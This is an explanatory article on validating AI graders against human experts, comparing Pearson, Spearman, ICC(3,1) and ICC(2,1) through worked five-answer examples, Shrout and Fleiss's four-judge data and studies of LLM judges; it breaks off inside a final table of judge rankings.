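# Association, consistency and absolute agreement: validating automated raters with Pearson, Spearman, ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1)

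## How an automated rater can differ from a human expert

An automated rater is an AI system that assigns scores, such as a language model that grades exam answers against a rubric (a written marking scheme). The things it scores, such as essays, exam answers or the outputs of other AI models, are called its targets. Before relying on the scores, people normally validate them: a human expert scores the same targets, and someone compares the two sets of scores to decide whether the AI's can replace the expert's.

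The comparison usually produces a coefficient, a number that is 1 when the match is perfect and near 0 when there is none. Four are common: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, and two forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), called ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1). They measure different things, so the same AI system can have a high Pearson's correlation and a low ICC(2,1).

Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, followed this procedure with 1,200 short answers from a second-year computing exam. Three instructors graded every answer independently, four language models graded the same answers, and the researchers compared each model with the instructors' consensus. They used ICC(2,1) to compare the instructors with one another but ICC(3,1) to compare the models with the instructors.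 Using a different ICC for each comparison requires judging which of the several kinds of difference between raters matter.

### Five kinds of difference

Suppose the expert scores three answers 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. The AI's scores can differ from these in five basic ways, and real raters usually differ in more than one of them.

The simplest difference is a constant offset, also called severity, leniency or systematic bias. For example, the AI gives 1, 4 and 7 where the expert gives 2, 5 and 8. Offsets can be large. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below them, yet their Pearson correlations with the human scores were almost the same,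 at .50 and .53. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of the harshest and most lenient of eleven models differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven models would be expected to differ more than two people do, but a comparison of standard deviations, which allows for this, still put the models' spread at 8 to 15 times the humans'.

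Models can also grade too generously. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), human graders gave Estonian trial-exam essays an average of 13.95 points out of 27, while a "harsh" version of a GPT grader gave an average of 18.2. These averages don't show that the gap is constant across essays, since a model that gave higher scores only to the weak essays would also have a higher average.

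An AI rater can compress the scale by using a narrower range of scores than the expert, so that the expert's 2, 5 and 8 become 4, 5 and 6. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reviews two such findings from higher education. In one, machine marks clustered towards the middle of the scale. In the other, machine marks on psychology essays were more lenient than the instructors' for weak work and harsher for strong work.

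Compression is easy to overestimate. Human scores include random error, and the essays one person scores highest include some scored too generously, so almost any second rater will score that group lower on average. For this reason, Sunkavalli treats the gaps in the Brazilian data as upper bounds: the models averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. The English essays allowed a better test because two people had scored each one. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared the models' scores with the second person's. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth, a set of long narratives.

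An AI can also rank items much as a human does but score them further apart. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a language model and one human scored code that software had reconstructed from compiled programs, before and after a second model tidied it up. Their rankings were similar (a Spearman correlation of .77), but the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times larger in the AI's scores. One human and 20 pairs of outputs are too few to tell which rater got the size of the gap right.

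A third possibility is a curved relation that keeps the order. For example, the AI might give 2, 7 and 8. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap between the first and second answers has grown from three points to five, and the gap between the second and third has shrunk to one. A model would behave like this if it gave most of the marks to any answer with the right central idea and separated good answers from excellent ones only slightly. Not every automated rater has this problem. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found that each model's Pearson, Spearman and ICC values were close together, and inferred that the relation to the human grades was mostly linear.

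With random error, the AI scores the middle answer 4 on one run and 6 on the next, even though the answer hasn't changed. Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a language model's output. When Sunkavalli repeated the scoring with the temperature at zero, the variation between runs fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the model.

Finally, the AI may disagree with the expert about particular kinds of answer. Suppose it matches the expert on most answers but takes two points off any written in informal language, so an informal answer worth 5 always gets 3. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the model Qwen 2.5 72B consistently gave essays with informal language or non-native phrasing lower scores than the human reference did. Agreement may also vary by question. In the computing exam, the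 models' agreement with the instructors declined from questions about simple look-up commands to questions about advanced system management.

Averaging several runs reduces random error, because the high and low scores cancel, but it doesn't remove a penalty that recurs on every run. A validation study can still confuse the two. Shrout and Fleiss (1979) pointed out in *Intraclass Correlations*, the paper that gave ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) their labels, that if each rater scores each target only once, the data can't separate a rater's particular reaction to a target from chance. Most comparisons of one column of AI scores with one column of human scores have this limitation, so their coefficients count both as unexplained disagreement.

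### Association, consistency and absolute agreement

How much these differences affect a coefficient depends on the kind of match it measures. The weakest kind is association, which requires only that one rater's scores rise when the other's do, whatever the actual values. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks, so only the order matters. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues call strong association necessary but not sufficient for agreement. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, warns that an AI judge with a constant offset in strictness can have a high Pearson correlation even when its grades are far from the human scale.

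Consistency is a stricter standard than association. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) describes it as the degree to which one rater's score equals the other's plus a fixed amount. Consistent raters therefore put the same distances between targets, even if one scores higher overall. ICC(3,1) measures this. In the literature on AI raters, "self-consistency" instead means that a model repeats its own scores from run to run. A model can do that perfectly and still space the answers quite differently from the expert.

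Absolute agreement means that both raters give the same target the same score. ICC(2,1) measures it, and Shrout and Fleiss use it to ask whether the raters are interchangeable.

A scatter plot can show how these measures differ. Each target is a point, with the human score on the horizontal axis and the AI's score on the vertical axis. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) uses such a plot to explain the original form of the intraclass correlation. This is high when the points spread out along the line of equality, where both scores are the same, and stay close to it. Absolute agreement requires this same pattern. For consistency, the points may lie along any line parallel to the line of equality. Pearson's correlation is high when they lie along a rising straight line of any slope, and Spearman's is high when they lie along any rising curve.

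The effect of each difference on each coefficient follows from the picture:

| Difference | AI's scores where the expert gives 2, 5, 8 | Pearson | Spearman | Consistency, ICC(3,1) | Absolute agreement, ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1, 4, 7 | no effect | no effect | no effect | lower |
| Compression | 4, 5, 6 | no effect | no effect | lower | lower |
| Curved relation, order kept | 2, 7, 8 | lower | no effect | lower | lower |
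| Random error | 2, 4, 8 on one run; 2, 6, 8 on the next | lower | lower if the order changes | lower | lower |
| Disagreement about kinds of answer | 2, 3, 8 (the middle answer is informal) | lower | lower if the order changes | lower | lower |

The entries for compression are exact only if the AI can give fractional scores. If it can give only whole points, strong compression gives some neighbouring answers the same score, which also lowers the Pearson and Spearman correlations slightly.

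### From Pearson's correlation to six forms of ICC

The two correlations are the oldest of these tools. Karl Pearson developed his in the 1890s, and Charles Spearman published the version for ranks in 1904. Both suit pairs of unlike quantities, such as weight and length, which can't meaningfully be equal. The intraclass correlation, which Ronald Fisher set out in the 1920s, is for repeated measurements of one quantity. Pearson's formula compares each score with that rater's own average, while Fisher's compares all the scores with one common average. If a rater always scores two points too low, this therefore reduces Fisher's coefficient but doesn't change Pearson's.

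Fisher's approach also extends to more than two raters, because it divides up variance, a measure of spread. Scores vary partly because the targets differ in quality and partly because the raters disagree. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, describe an ICC as the proportion of variance that can be attributed to differences between subjects and generalised over raters. It is high when the differences between targets are much larger than the disagreement between raters, so the same disagreement produces a lower ICC among very similar essays than among essays that differ widely in quality.

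The variance in scores from Sunkavalli's twelve models can be divided this way, though the disagreement is among the models and not with people. Differences between the essays and between their set topics made up about 60% of the variance. Differences in the models' average levels, which are offsets, made up 16.7%, disagreement over particular essays and topics about 15%, and variation between repeated runs 7.8%. An absolute-agreement ICC counts the 16.7% as disagreement, while a consistency ICC excludes it.

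By the 1970s researchers were using several versions of the ICC. Shrout and Fleiss complained that many did not know the versions differed, and that those who did often failed to report which one they had used. In their worked example, with four judges and six targets, the same ratings gave an ICC(2,1) of .29 and an ICC(3,1) of .71. They distinguished six forms, one for each combination of three study designs and two units of analysis. In the first design each target has its own set of raters, while in the other two the same raters score every target, as when an AI and an expert both mark a whole batch.

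The second and third designs differ in whether the raters are random or fixed. Random raters are a sample from a larger population to which the researcher wants to generalize, while fixed raters are the only ones of interest. Whether an AI system is a random or a fixed rater is disputed. Depending on the unit of analysis, an ICC measures the reliability of either one rater's score (a single measure) or the mean of several raters' scores (an average measure). In ICC(3,1), the 3 stands for the design with fixed raters and the 1 for a single rating.

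The labels ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1) pair consistency with fixed raters and absolute agreement with random raters, but whether raters are fixed or random is a separate choice from which kind of agreement to measure. McGraw and Wong's 1996 notation labels the kind of agreement directly. ICC(C,1) measures consistency and has the same formula as ICC(3,1), while ICC(A,1) measures absolute agreement and has the same formula as ICC(2,1). According to ten Hove and colleagues, several methodological articles still confuse the two choices.

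Plain correlations remain common in the validation of AI raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that evaluate medical text and dialogue, examined 13 studies that reported a correlation with experts, ten using Pearson's and three Spearman's. The correlations ranged from .40 to .94, with a median of .69. The review advises readers to interpret correlation and agreement separately. Neither coefficient detects a constant offset, so a model with a correlation of .94 could still be two points harsher than the experts on every case.

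Whether a constant offset is a fault depends on how the scores are used. If someone only wants the ten best essays out of a hundred, it doesn't matter if the AI marks every essay two points too low. But if the pass mark is 5, a student who deserves a 6 gets a 4 and fails. No calculation on the two sets of scores can therefore settle whether the offset should count against the model. The same is true if the AI compresses the range of scores, or curves the scale without changing the order.

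## The four coefficients computed on the same scores

Five exam answers are enough to work out every coefficient by hand. Suppose a human expert scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a ten-point scale, and four automated raters score the same answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Rater A (offset) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
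| Rater B (compressed) | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater C (curved) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Rater D (noisy) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Rater A adds three points to every human score. Rater B halves each score's distance from the average of 4. Rater C takes one point off the first four answers and adds four points to the last, which keeps the order but makes the relationship to the human scores nonlinear. Rater D uses the same five scores as the human but swaps those of answers 1 and 2, and those of answers 4 and 5.

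The mean absolute error is the simplest measure of a rater's distance from the human. It is the average gap between their scores, regardless of direction, and it is 3 points for rater A, 0.6 for B, 1.6 for C and 0.8 for D.

### Pearson r and Spearman rho

Pearson r is computed from deviations, the differences between a rater's scores and that rater's average. The human's deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares add to 10, and dividing this by one less than the number of answers gives the variance, 10/4 = 2.5. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 1.58, which measures spread in score points.

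The covariance applies the same recipe to two raters at once. For each answer, multiply the human's deviation by the AI's, then add up the products and divide by one less than the number of answers. The result is positive when the two raters tend to go above their own averages on the same answers. Pearson r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. In the notation of de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, with x for the human's scores and y for the AI's:

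r = s_xy / (s_x s_y)

Here s_xy is the covariance and s_x and s_y are the standard deviations.

Rater A's scores average 7, so their deviations are also −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the average removes the offset. The covariance and the product of the standard deviations are both 2.5, so r is 1.

Rater B's deviations are half the human's, which halves the covariance to 1.25. B's standard deviation is also half the human's, so the product of the two standard deviations in the denominator falls to 1.25 and r is again 1.

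Rater C's deviations are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6. The covariance is 5 and the product of the standard deviations is 5.59, so r is .89. For rater D, the covariance is 2 and the product is 2.5, so r is .80.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Rater C ranks the answers exactly as the human does, so the 10 counts only as the highest score and rho is 1. Rater D's ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, and rho is .80. This equals D's Pearson r because the human's and D's scores are already evenly spaced, so ranking them only changes the starting number.

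Tied scores share the average of the ranks they occupy. If rater B could give only whole points and scored the answers 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, the ranks would be 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, and both rho and r would fall to .95. Real comparisons can also pair whole-number scores with fractional ones. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate an AI judge's reliability from a small number of human scores. The AI always gives a whole number, but the average of several human scores may be a fraction.

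### Mean squares and the two ICCs

The intraclass coefficients come from analysis of variance, which takes all the scores from all the raters and divides their squared distances from the overall average among several sources. With k raters who all score the same n targets, Shrout and Fleiss use three mean squares:

- BMS, between targets, is large when the targets' average scores differ widely.
- JMS, between judges, is large when the raters' average scores differ widely.
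- EMS, the residual, measures the disagreement left over after allowing for each target's average and each rater's average.

The formulas are:

ICC(3,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS)

ICC(2,1) = (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n)

The formulas for ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1) differ only in the last term of the ICC(2,1) denominator, the only place where JMS appears. The coefficients for the average of several raters use the same mean squares.

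For the human and rater A, k is 2 and n is 5. The overall average of the ten scores is 5.5.

The first step is to average the two raters' scores for each answer, which gives 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The squared distances of these averages from the overall mean, 5.5, add up to 10. Each average is of two scores, so the sum of squares between answers is 2 × 10 = 20.

The raters' averages are 4 and 7, each 1.5 from the overall average of 5.5. The squared distances are 2.25 each and add up to 4.5. Each rater gave five scores, so the sum of squares between raters is 5 × 4.5 = 22.5.

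The residual is the difference between each actual score and the score that the averages predict. The predicted score is the answer's average plus the rater's average minus the overall average. For the first answer, this gives 3.5 + 4 − 5.5 = 2 for the human and 3.5 + 7 − 5.5 = 5 for rater A. Both predictions match the actual scores, as do those for the other eight scores, so every residual is zero.

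Each sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of values free to vary once the averages are known, gives a mean square:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between answers | 20 | 4 | BMS = 5 |
| Between raters | 22.5 | 1 | JMS = 22.5 |
| Residual | 0 | 4 | EMS = 0 |
| Total | 42.5 | 9 | |

So ICC(3,1) = (5 − 0) / (5 + 0) = 1, and ICC(2,1) = 5 / (5 + 0 + 2 × 22.5/5) = 5/14 = .36.

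The formulas are easier to interpret as shares of variance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which uses ICC(2,1) to compare AI judges, derives three variances from the mean squares. The variance due to the answers is (BMS − EMS)/k, the variance due to the judges is (JMS − EMS)/n, and the residual variance is EMS. ICC(2,1) is the answers' variance divided by the sum of all three, and ICC(3,1) leaves the judges' variance out of that sum. For the human and rater A, the three variances are 2.5, 4.5 and 0, so ICC(2,1) is 2.5/7 = .36 and ICC(3,1) is 2.5/2.5 = 1.

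EMS is subtracted from the other mean squares because noise inflates them. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* (Fang, Hutson and Yu, 2025) gives the expected value of each mean square. For JMS, this is the residual variance plus n times the variance due to the raters. Two equally severe raters will still have slightly different averages over five answers by chance, and JMS will then be about as large as EMS. Subtracting EMS is meant to leave only the real difference between raters.

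### The formulas for two raters

Most validations compare one column of AI scores with one column of human scores. The mean squares then depend only on the sums and differences of the paired scores, as in the two-rater formula in the textbook chapter *diagnostic tests, roc curves, and measures of agreement*. Let s_T² be the variance of the sums x + y, s_d² the variance of the differences y − x, and D the difference between the two raters' averages. Then:

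BMS = s_T²/2

EMS = s_d²/2

JMS = nD²/2

The variance of a sum is s_x² + s_y² + 2s_xy, and the variance of a difference is s_x² + s_y² − 2s_xy. It follows that BMS − EMS = 2s_xy, while BMS + EMS = s_x² + s_y². The extra term in ICC(2,1), which is 2(JMS − EMS)/n for two raters, becomes D² − s_d²/n. Substituting these gives:

ICC(3,1) = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y²)

ICC(2,1) = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + D² − s_d²/n)

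Vallejos (2026), in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables*, gives Lin's concordance coefficient as this last fraction without the term s_d²/n.

Doubling the numerator and denominator of Pearson's r gives 2s_xy / (2s_x s_y), so r has the same numerator as ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1). The denominator of ICC(3,1), s_x² + s_y², exceeds that of r by (s_x − s_y)², which is zero only when the two raters have the same spread. When the covariance is positive, unequal spread therefore makes ICC(3,1) lower than r. An offset between the raters doesn't change the variances or the covariance, so of these three coefficients it affects only ICC(2,1), whose denominator also contains D.

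These are the ingredients for the four raters:

| Rater | 2s_xy | 2s_x s_y | s_x² + s_y² | D² | s_d²/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (offset) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| B (compressed) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| C (curved) | 10 | 11.18 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| D (noisy) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

And these are the results:

| Rater | Pearson r | Spearman rho | ICC(3,1) | ICC(2,1) | Mean absolute error |
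|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (offset) | 1 | 1 | 1 | .36 | 3 |
| B (compressed) | 1 | 1 | .80 | .83 | 0.6 |
| C (curved) | .89 | 1 | .67 | .71 | 1.6 |
| D (noisy) | .80 | .80 | .80 | .83 | 0.8 |

A curved scale can lower ICC(3,1) more than Pearson r, as it does for Rater C. The score of 10 makes the relation nonlinear, which lowers r to .89. It also makes C's standard deviation more than twice the human's, which lowers ICC(3,1) further, to .67.

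### How far apart the coefficients usually are

Raters A, B and C are extreme cases, but de Raadt and colleagues worked out the general effect of unequal spread. The gap between r and ICC(3,1) is r(s_x − s_y)² / (s_x² + s_y²), so for a given r it depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, regardless of which rater has the wider spread. The gap is at most .05 when one standard deviation is 1.4 times the other, at most .10 when it is 1.6 times, and at most .20 when it is twice, as with rater B. An AI can therefore compress the scale noticeably and still have an ICC(3,1) close to its Pearson r.

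They also compared the coefficients on simulated data. They drew scores from two raters for 200 targets, sorted the scores into five categories and repeated this 10,000 times in each of eight conditions. The conditions combined a high or moderate correlation, averages that were equal or half a point apart, and standard deviations that were equal or in a ratio of about 1.4. Pearson, Spearman and ICC(3,1) were within .10 of one another in every sample. The results were similar for real ratings, in which seven pathologists had classified 118 tissue samples on a five-point scale. Across the 21 pairs of pathologists, Pearson and ICC(3,1) never differed by more than .02.

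This is good evidence that the choice between Pearson r and ICC(3,1) seldom matters when the raters have similar spreads. We can learn little from it about ICC(2,1), which the comparison did not include. The most similar coefficient it included was quadratic weighted kappa, which is for ratings in ordered categories and, like ICC(2,1), has the squared difference between the averages in its denominator. Kappa differed from ICC(3,1) by more than .10 in 648 of the 10,000 samples when the correlation was high, the spreads were equal and the averages were half a standard deviation apart.

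Larger offsets lower ICC(2,1) much more, because D is squared. If the two raters have the same standard deviation s and there are many targets, ICC(2,1) is approximately r / (1 + (D/s)²/2). An offset of half a standard deviation then lowers the coefficient by about 11%, an offset of one standard deviation lowers it by a third, and an offset of two lowers it by two thirds. Rater A's offset of 3 points is 1.9 times the human's standard deviation.

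Published coefficients can also indicate how the underlying scores differ. For example, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues found close Pearson and ICC(3,1) values, which suggests that the models' grades were spread about as widely as the instructors' grades. These values can't show whether the models were harsher or more lenient than the instructors, so the researchers used separate measures of error and bias for that.

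An ICC(2,1) close to Pearson r shows that the two sets of scores differ little in both spread and mean. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared scores from the language model GPT-5.4 with a consensus of human raters. The Pearson correlation was .759, and ICC(A,1), another name for ICC(2,1), was .746. Differences in spread and mean therefore lowered the coefficient by less than 2%, and nearly all the disagreement was about individual cases.

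The choice of measure still affected how the model compared with people in that study. Among six sources of ratings, the model came third on the Pearson and Spearman correlations, second on ICC(A,1) and first on mean absolute error.

### Rater A against rater D

The choice of coefficient matters far more in the worked example, where it changes which rater ranks higher. Rater A gets 1 on Pearson r, Spearman rho and ICC(3,1), and rater D gets .80 on all three. But A's scores differ from the human's by 3 points on every answer, while D's never differ by more than 1. Only ICC(2,1) ranks D higher, with .83 for D and .36 for A.

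With a pass mark of 5, rater D passes the same two answers as the human, while rater A passes all five. But rater A picks the same best answer as the human, and D doesn't.

Subtracting 3 from all of rater A's scores would make them identical to the human's. Adding or subtracting a constant would not correct rater D's scores, because the swapped answers would stay in the wrong order. A's low ICC(2,1) thus reflects a large error that is easy to remove in this example.

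Raters B and D have the same ICC(3,1), .80, and the same ICC(2,1), .83, although B has compressed the scale evenly and D has put four of the five answers in the wrong order. Their Pearson correlations differ, at 1 for B and .80 for D. Unequal spread accounts for all of B's loss in ICC(3,1), while D's loss comes entirely from disagreement about individual answers, since the spreads are equal.

### Why ICC(2,1) can be higher than ICC(3,1)

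For raters B, C and D, ICC(2,1) is slightly higher than ICC(3,1), even though absolute agreement is a stricter standard than consistency. Shrout and Fleiss wrote only that ICC(2,1) is lower "in most cases".

The correction for noise causes this. Rater D and the human both average exactly 4, so JMS is 0, while EMS is 0.5. The estimated variance due to the raters is therefore (0 − 0.5)/5 = −0.1. The estimate can be negative, even though a real variance can't, because it is calculated by subtraction. Here the two averages are closer together than chance alone would normally make them, so the correction subtracts more than the observed variation between them. This lowers the denominator of the two-rater formula from 5 to 4.8 and raises the coefficient from .80 to .83.

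With a positive covariance, ICC(2,1) exceeds ICC(3,1) whenever D² is smaller than s_d²/n. This means the difference between the raters' averages is smaller than its standard error, the amount it would typically vary from one sample of answers to another. If two raters have no real offset and their errors are normally distributed, this happens in roughly two samples out of three, so it doesn't indicate a software error.

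The excess is negligible in a large sample because s_d² is divided by n. With 500 answers and the same variances, rater D's ICC(2,1) would be .80 to two decimal places, the same as its ICC(3,1).

In one simulation, Liljequist and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of scores for 20 subjects measured three times, with no offsets, and the average values of ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) were almost identical. They suggest treating nearly equal values as a sign that offsets are small or absent, and an ICC(3,1) well above ICC(2,1) as a sign that offsets are not negligible.

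The formal check for an offset between raters is the ratio JMS/EMS, which should be around 1 if there is no offset and rises as the offset grows. For a given offset, the ratio also rises with the number of targets, so a large validation study can detect an offset too small to matter in practice, and a small study can miss one that does matter. The estimated variance due to the raters, (JMS − EMS)/n, is a better guide to the size of the offset.

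Five answers are far too few to validate a real system. But human scores are expensive, so researchers often have to estimate a coefficient from a small sample, and a random one can be unrepresentative. Unell and colleagues use other language models to choose which items people will score. They look for a small set on which the AI judge agrees with those models about as much as it does on the whole collection. Across four coefficients and 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection. The method assumes that a set typical of agreement among models is also typical of agreement with people.

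### Four judges and six targets

The example in which Shrout and Fleiss obtained both .29 and .71 from the same ratings uses these scores:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Target 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 7.67 |
| Judge 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Judge 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 |
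| Mean | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 4.75 | 5.29 |

The judges mostly agree about which targets are good. All four give target 5 their highest score, and three of the four give target 2 their lowest or joint lowest. But their average scores range from 2.5 to 7.67, and judge 2's highest score, 5, is lower than judge 1's lowest, 6.

The mean squares are BMS = 11.24, JMS = 32.49 and EMS = 1.02. With k = 4 and n = 6:

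ICC(3,1) = (11.24 − 1.02) / (11.24 + 3 × 1.02) = 10.22/14.30 = .71

ICC(2,1) = 10.22 / (14.30 + 4 × (32.49 − 1.02)/6) = 10.22/35.28 = .29

The judges' term contributes 20.98 to the denominator of ICC(2,1), more than all the other terms combined. Differences between the targets make up 29% of the total variance, differences between the judges' averages 59%, and residual disagreement 12%. Leaving out the judges' 59% raises the targets' share of the remaining variance to 71%.

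The two-rater formulas show how unevenly this is distributed among the judges. Judge 1's Pearson correlation is .75 with both judge 2 and judge 4. ICC(3,1) is slightly higher for judge 2 (.75) than for judge 4 (.69), because judge 4's scores are spread more widely than judge 1's. ICC(2,1) is much lower for judge 2 (.13) than for judge 4 (.65), because judge 2 scores 5.2 points lower than judge 1 on average, while judge 4 scores 1 point lower.

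## The view that preserving order is enough

Judge 2 in the last example scored about five points lower than judge 1, yet both gave target 5 their highest score. Someone who only wants to know which target is best could use either judge. The case for validating automated raters by correlation starts from uses like this, where only the order of the scores matters. A company may want to know which of two chatbots gives better answers. A safety team that has thousands of conversations but time to read only fifty may want to start with the worst.

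A second argument is that the numbers on a scoring scale are often arbitrary. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested 48 AI judges, some of which were the same language model asked to score in different ways: with a number from 0 to 100, with a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", or with a yes or no. The human reference was a ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. The voters didn't give scores, so there is no human score to compare with an AI's 73 out of 100, and absolute agreement has no meaning here. But the judges and the voters both ranked the AI systems, and those rankings can be compared.

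Rank correlation is also unaffected by any monotone change of scale, which is one that keeps higher scores higher. Some judges in *JuStRank* exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, the model Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. The model overstated the stronger system's lead but still picked the right winner.

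### Outliers and curves

Pearson r and Spearman rho can lead to different choices of rater. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares them with Kendall's tau. In its simplest form, tau is the share of all pairs of targets that both raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the paper's examples, Pearson r is higher for a rater whose scores have a noisy but roughly straight relation to the human scores, and tau is higher for a rater whose scores have a strongly curved relation to them but put the targets in perfect order. Spearman rho is high for both raters.

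Pearson r is also sensitive to outliers. When Deutsch and colleagues added one extreme point to the noisy rater's data, r rose to .99, while tau was .82. A five-point rubric can't produce such an extreme score, but a few blank answers that everyone scores 1 can also raise r, though by less.

Ranks have the opposite weakness, because they treat a tiny gap between two targets the same as a large one. According to *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), this is why in 2014 an annual competition for machine-translation metrics adopted Pearson r for comparing whole translation systems. Many of the systems had nearly equal scores, and the rank coefficients heavily penalised any metric that swapped them.

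### Ties

Coarse rubrics produce many ties. In the translation data that Deutsch and colleagues used, up to 53% of pairs had the same human score, and a grader based on GPT-4 gave the same score to between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Their example of the problem has six translations and two automated raters. The table adds Pearson r and Spearman rho to their figures for tau and for the share of pairs that each rater orders, or ties, as the human does:

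| | Scores | Pearson r | Spearman rho | Kendall's tau | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | | |
| First rater | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | .71 | .92 | .78 | 93% |
| Second rater | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | .83 | .85 | .77 | 60% |

The second rater scores higher on Pearson r, the first scores higher on Spearman rho, and the two are nearly equal on tau (here adjusted for ties). Deutsch and colleagues recommend the share of matched pairs, which gives a rater credit for reproducing ties.

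Whether a rater deserves that credit depends on what a tie in the human scores means. The translation scores came from experts who counted errors, so two translations with no errors are probably equally good. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point out that ties on a scale of 1 to 5 may be less reliable. Two essays that both get a 3 can differ in quality, and an AI that scores them differently may be right.

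Averaging several scores removes many ties. For example, three people using a five-point scale can produce 13 different averages. When Gao and colleagues averaged up to ten runs of a GPT grader, its Pearson and Spearman correlations with human scores of single responses rose, while Kendall's tau hardly changed. A Spearman rho from a single run is therefore not directly comparable with a rho from the average of ten runs.

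### Single responses and whole systems

Researchers can correlate the scores of individual responses, or average each system's scores and correlate the averages. Correlating individual scores tests whether the rater can tell a good response from a poor one. Correlating averages tests whether the rater can tell which system is better overall, and this correlation can be high even when the one for individual responses is low.

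Suppose every answer from system X is half a point better than the matching answer from system Y, and an AI judge's random errors have a standard deviation of two points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the judge will score X's answer higher in only about 57% of single comparisons. If its scores are averaged over 100 answers from each system, most of the error cancels, and the judge will put X ahead about 96% of the time.

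But averaging doesn't remove a preference for one system. If the same judge also gives every answer from Y an extra point, it will put Y ahead about 96% of the time, and averaging over more answers will make this wrong result even more likely. Gera and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how a judge's errors are spread across systems as well as on how many it makes. They found that judges who were better at assessing single responses were not always better at ranking systems.

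The gap between the two levels can be large. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compares AI judges that assess whether search results are relevant. One group of judges ranked search systems almost as people did, with Spearman and Kendall correlations above .9, but their agreement with people on single results was low, with a Cohen's kappa of about .18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

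*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found a similar gap among three AI judges that scored 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The judges' rankings of the models had an average Spearman correlation of .99. For single responses from the same model, the average Pearson correlation was .72 and the average ICC(2,1) was .67. The models were easy to rank because their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of ten. The study compared the judges only with one another on these measures, so the .99 doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way.

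A judge that agrees poorly with people on single responses may also rank systems poorly. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with one human vote:

| Judge | Single comparisons (kappa) | Ranking of systems (Spearman) | Ranking of systems (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .30 | .97 | .89 |
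| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .27 | .97 | .89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .22 | .78 | .67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .20 | .78 | .67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .05 | .22 | .17 |

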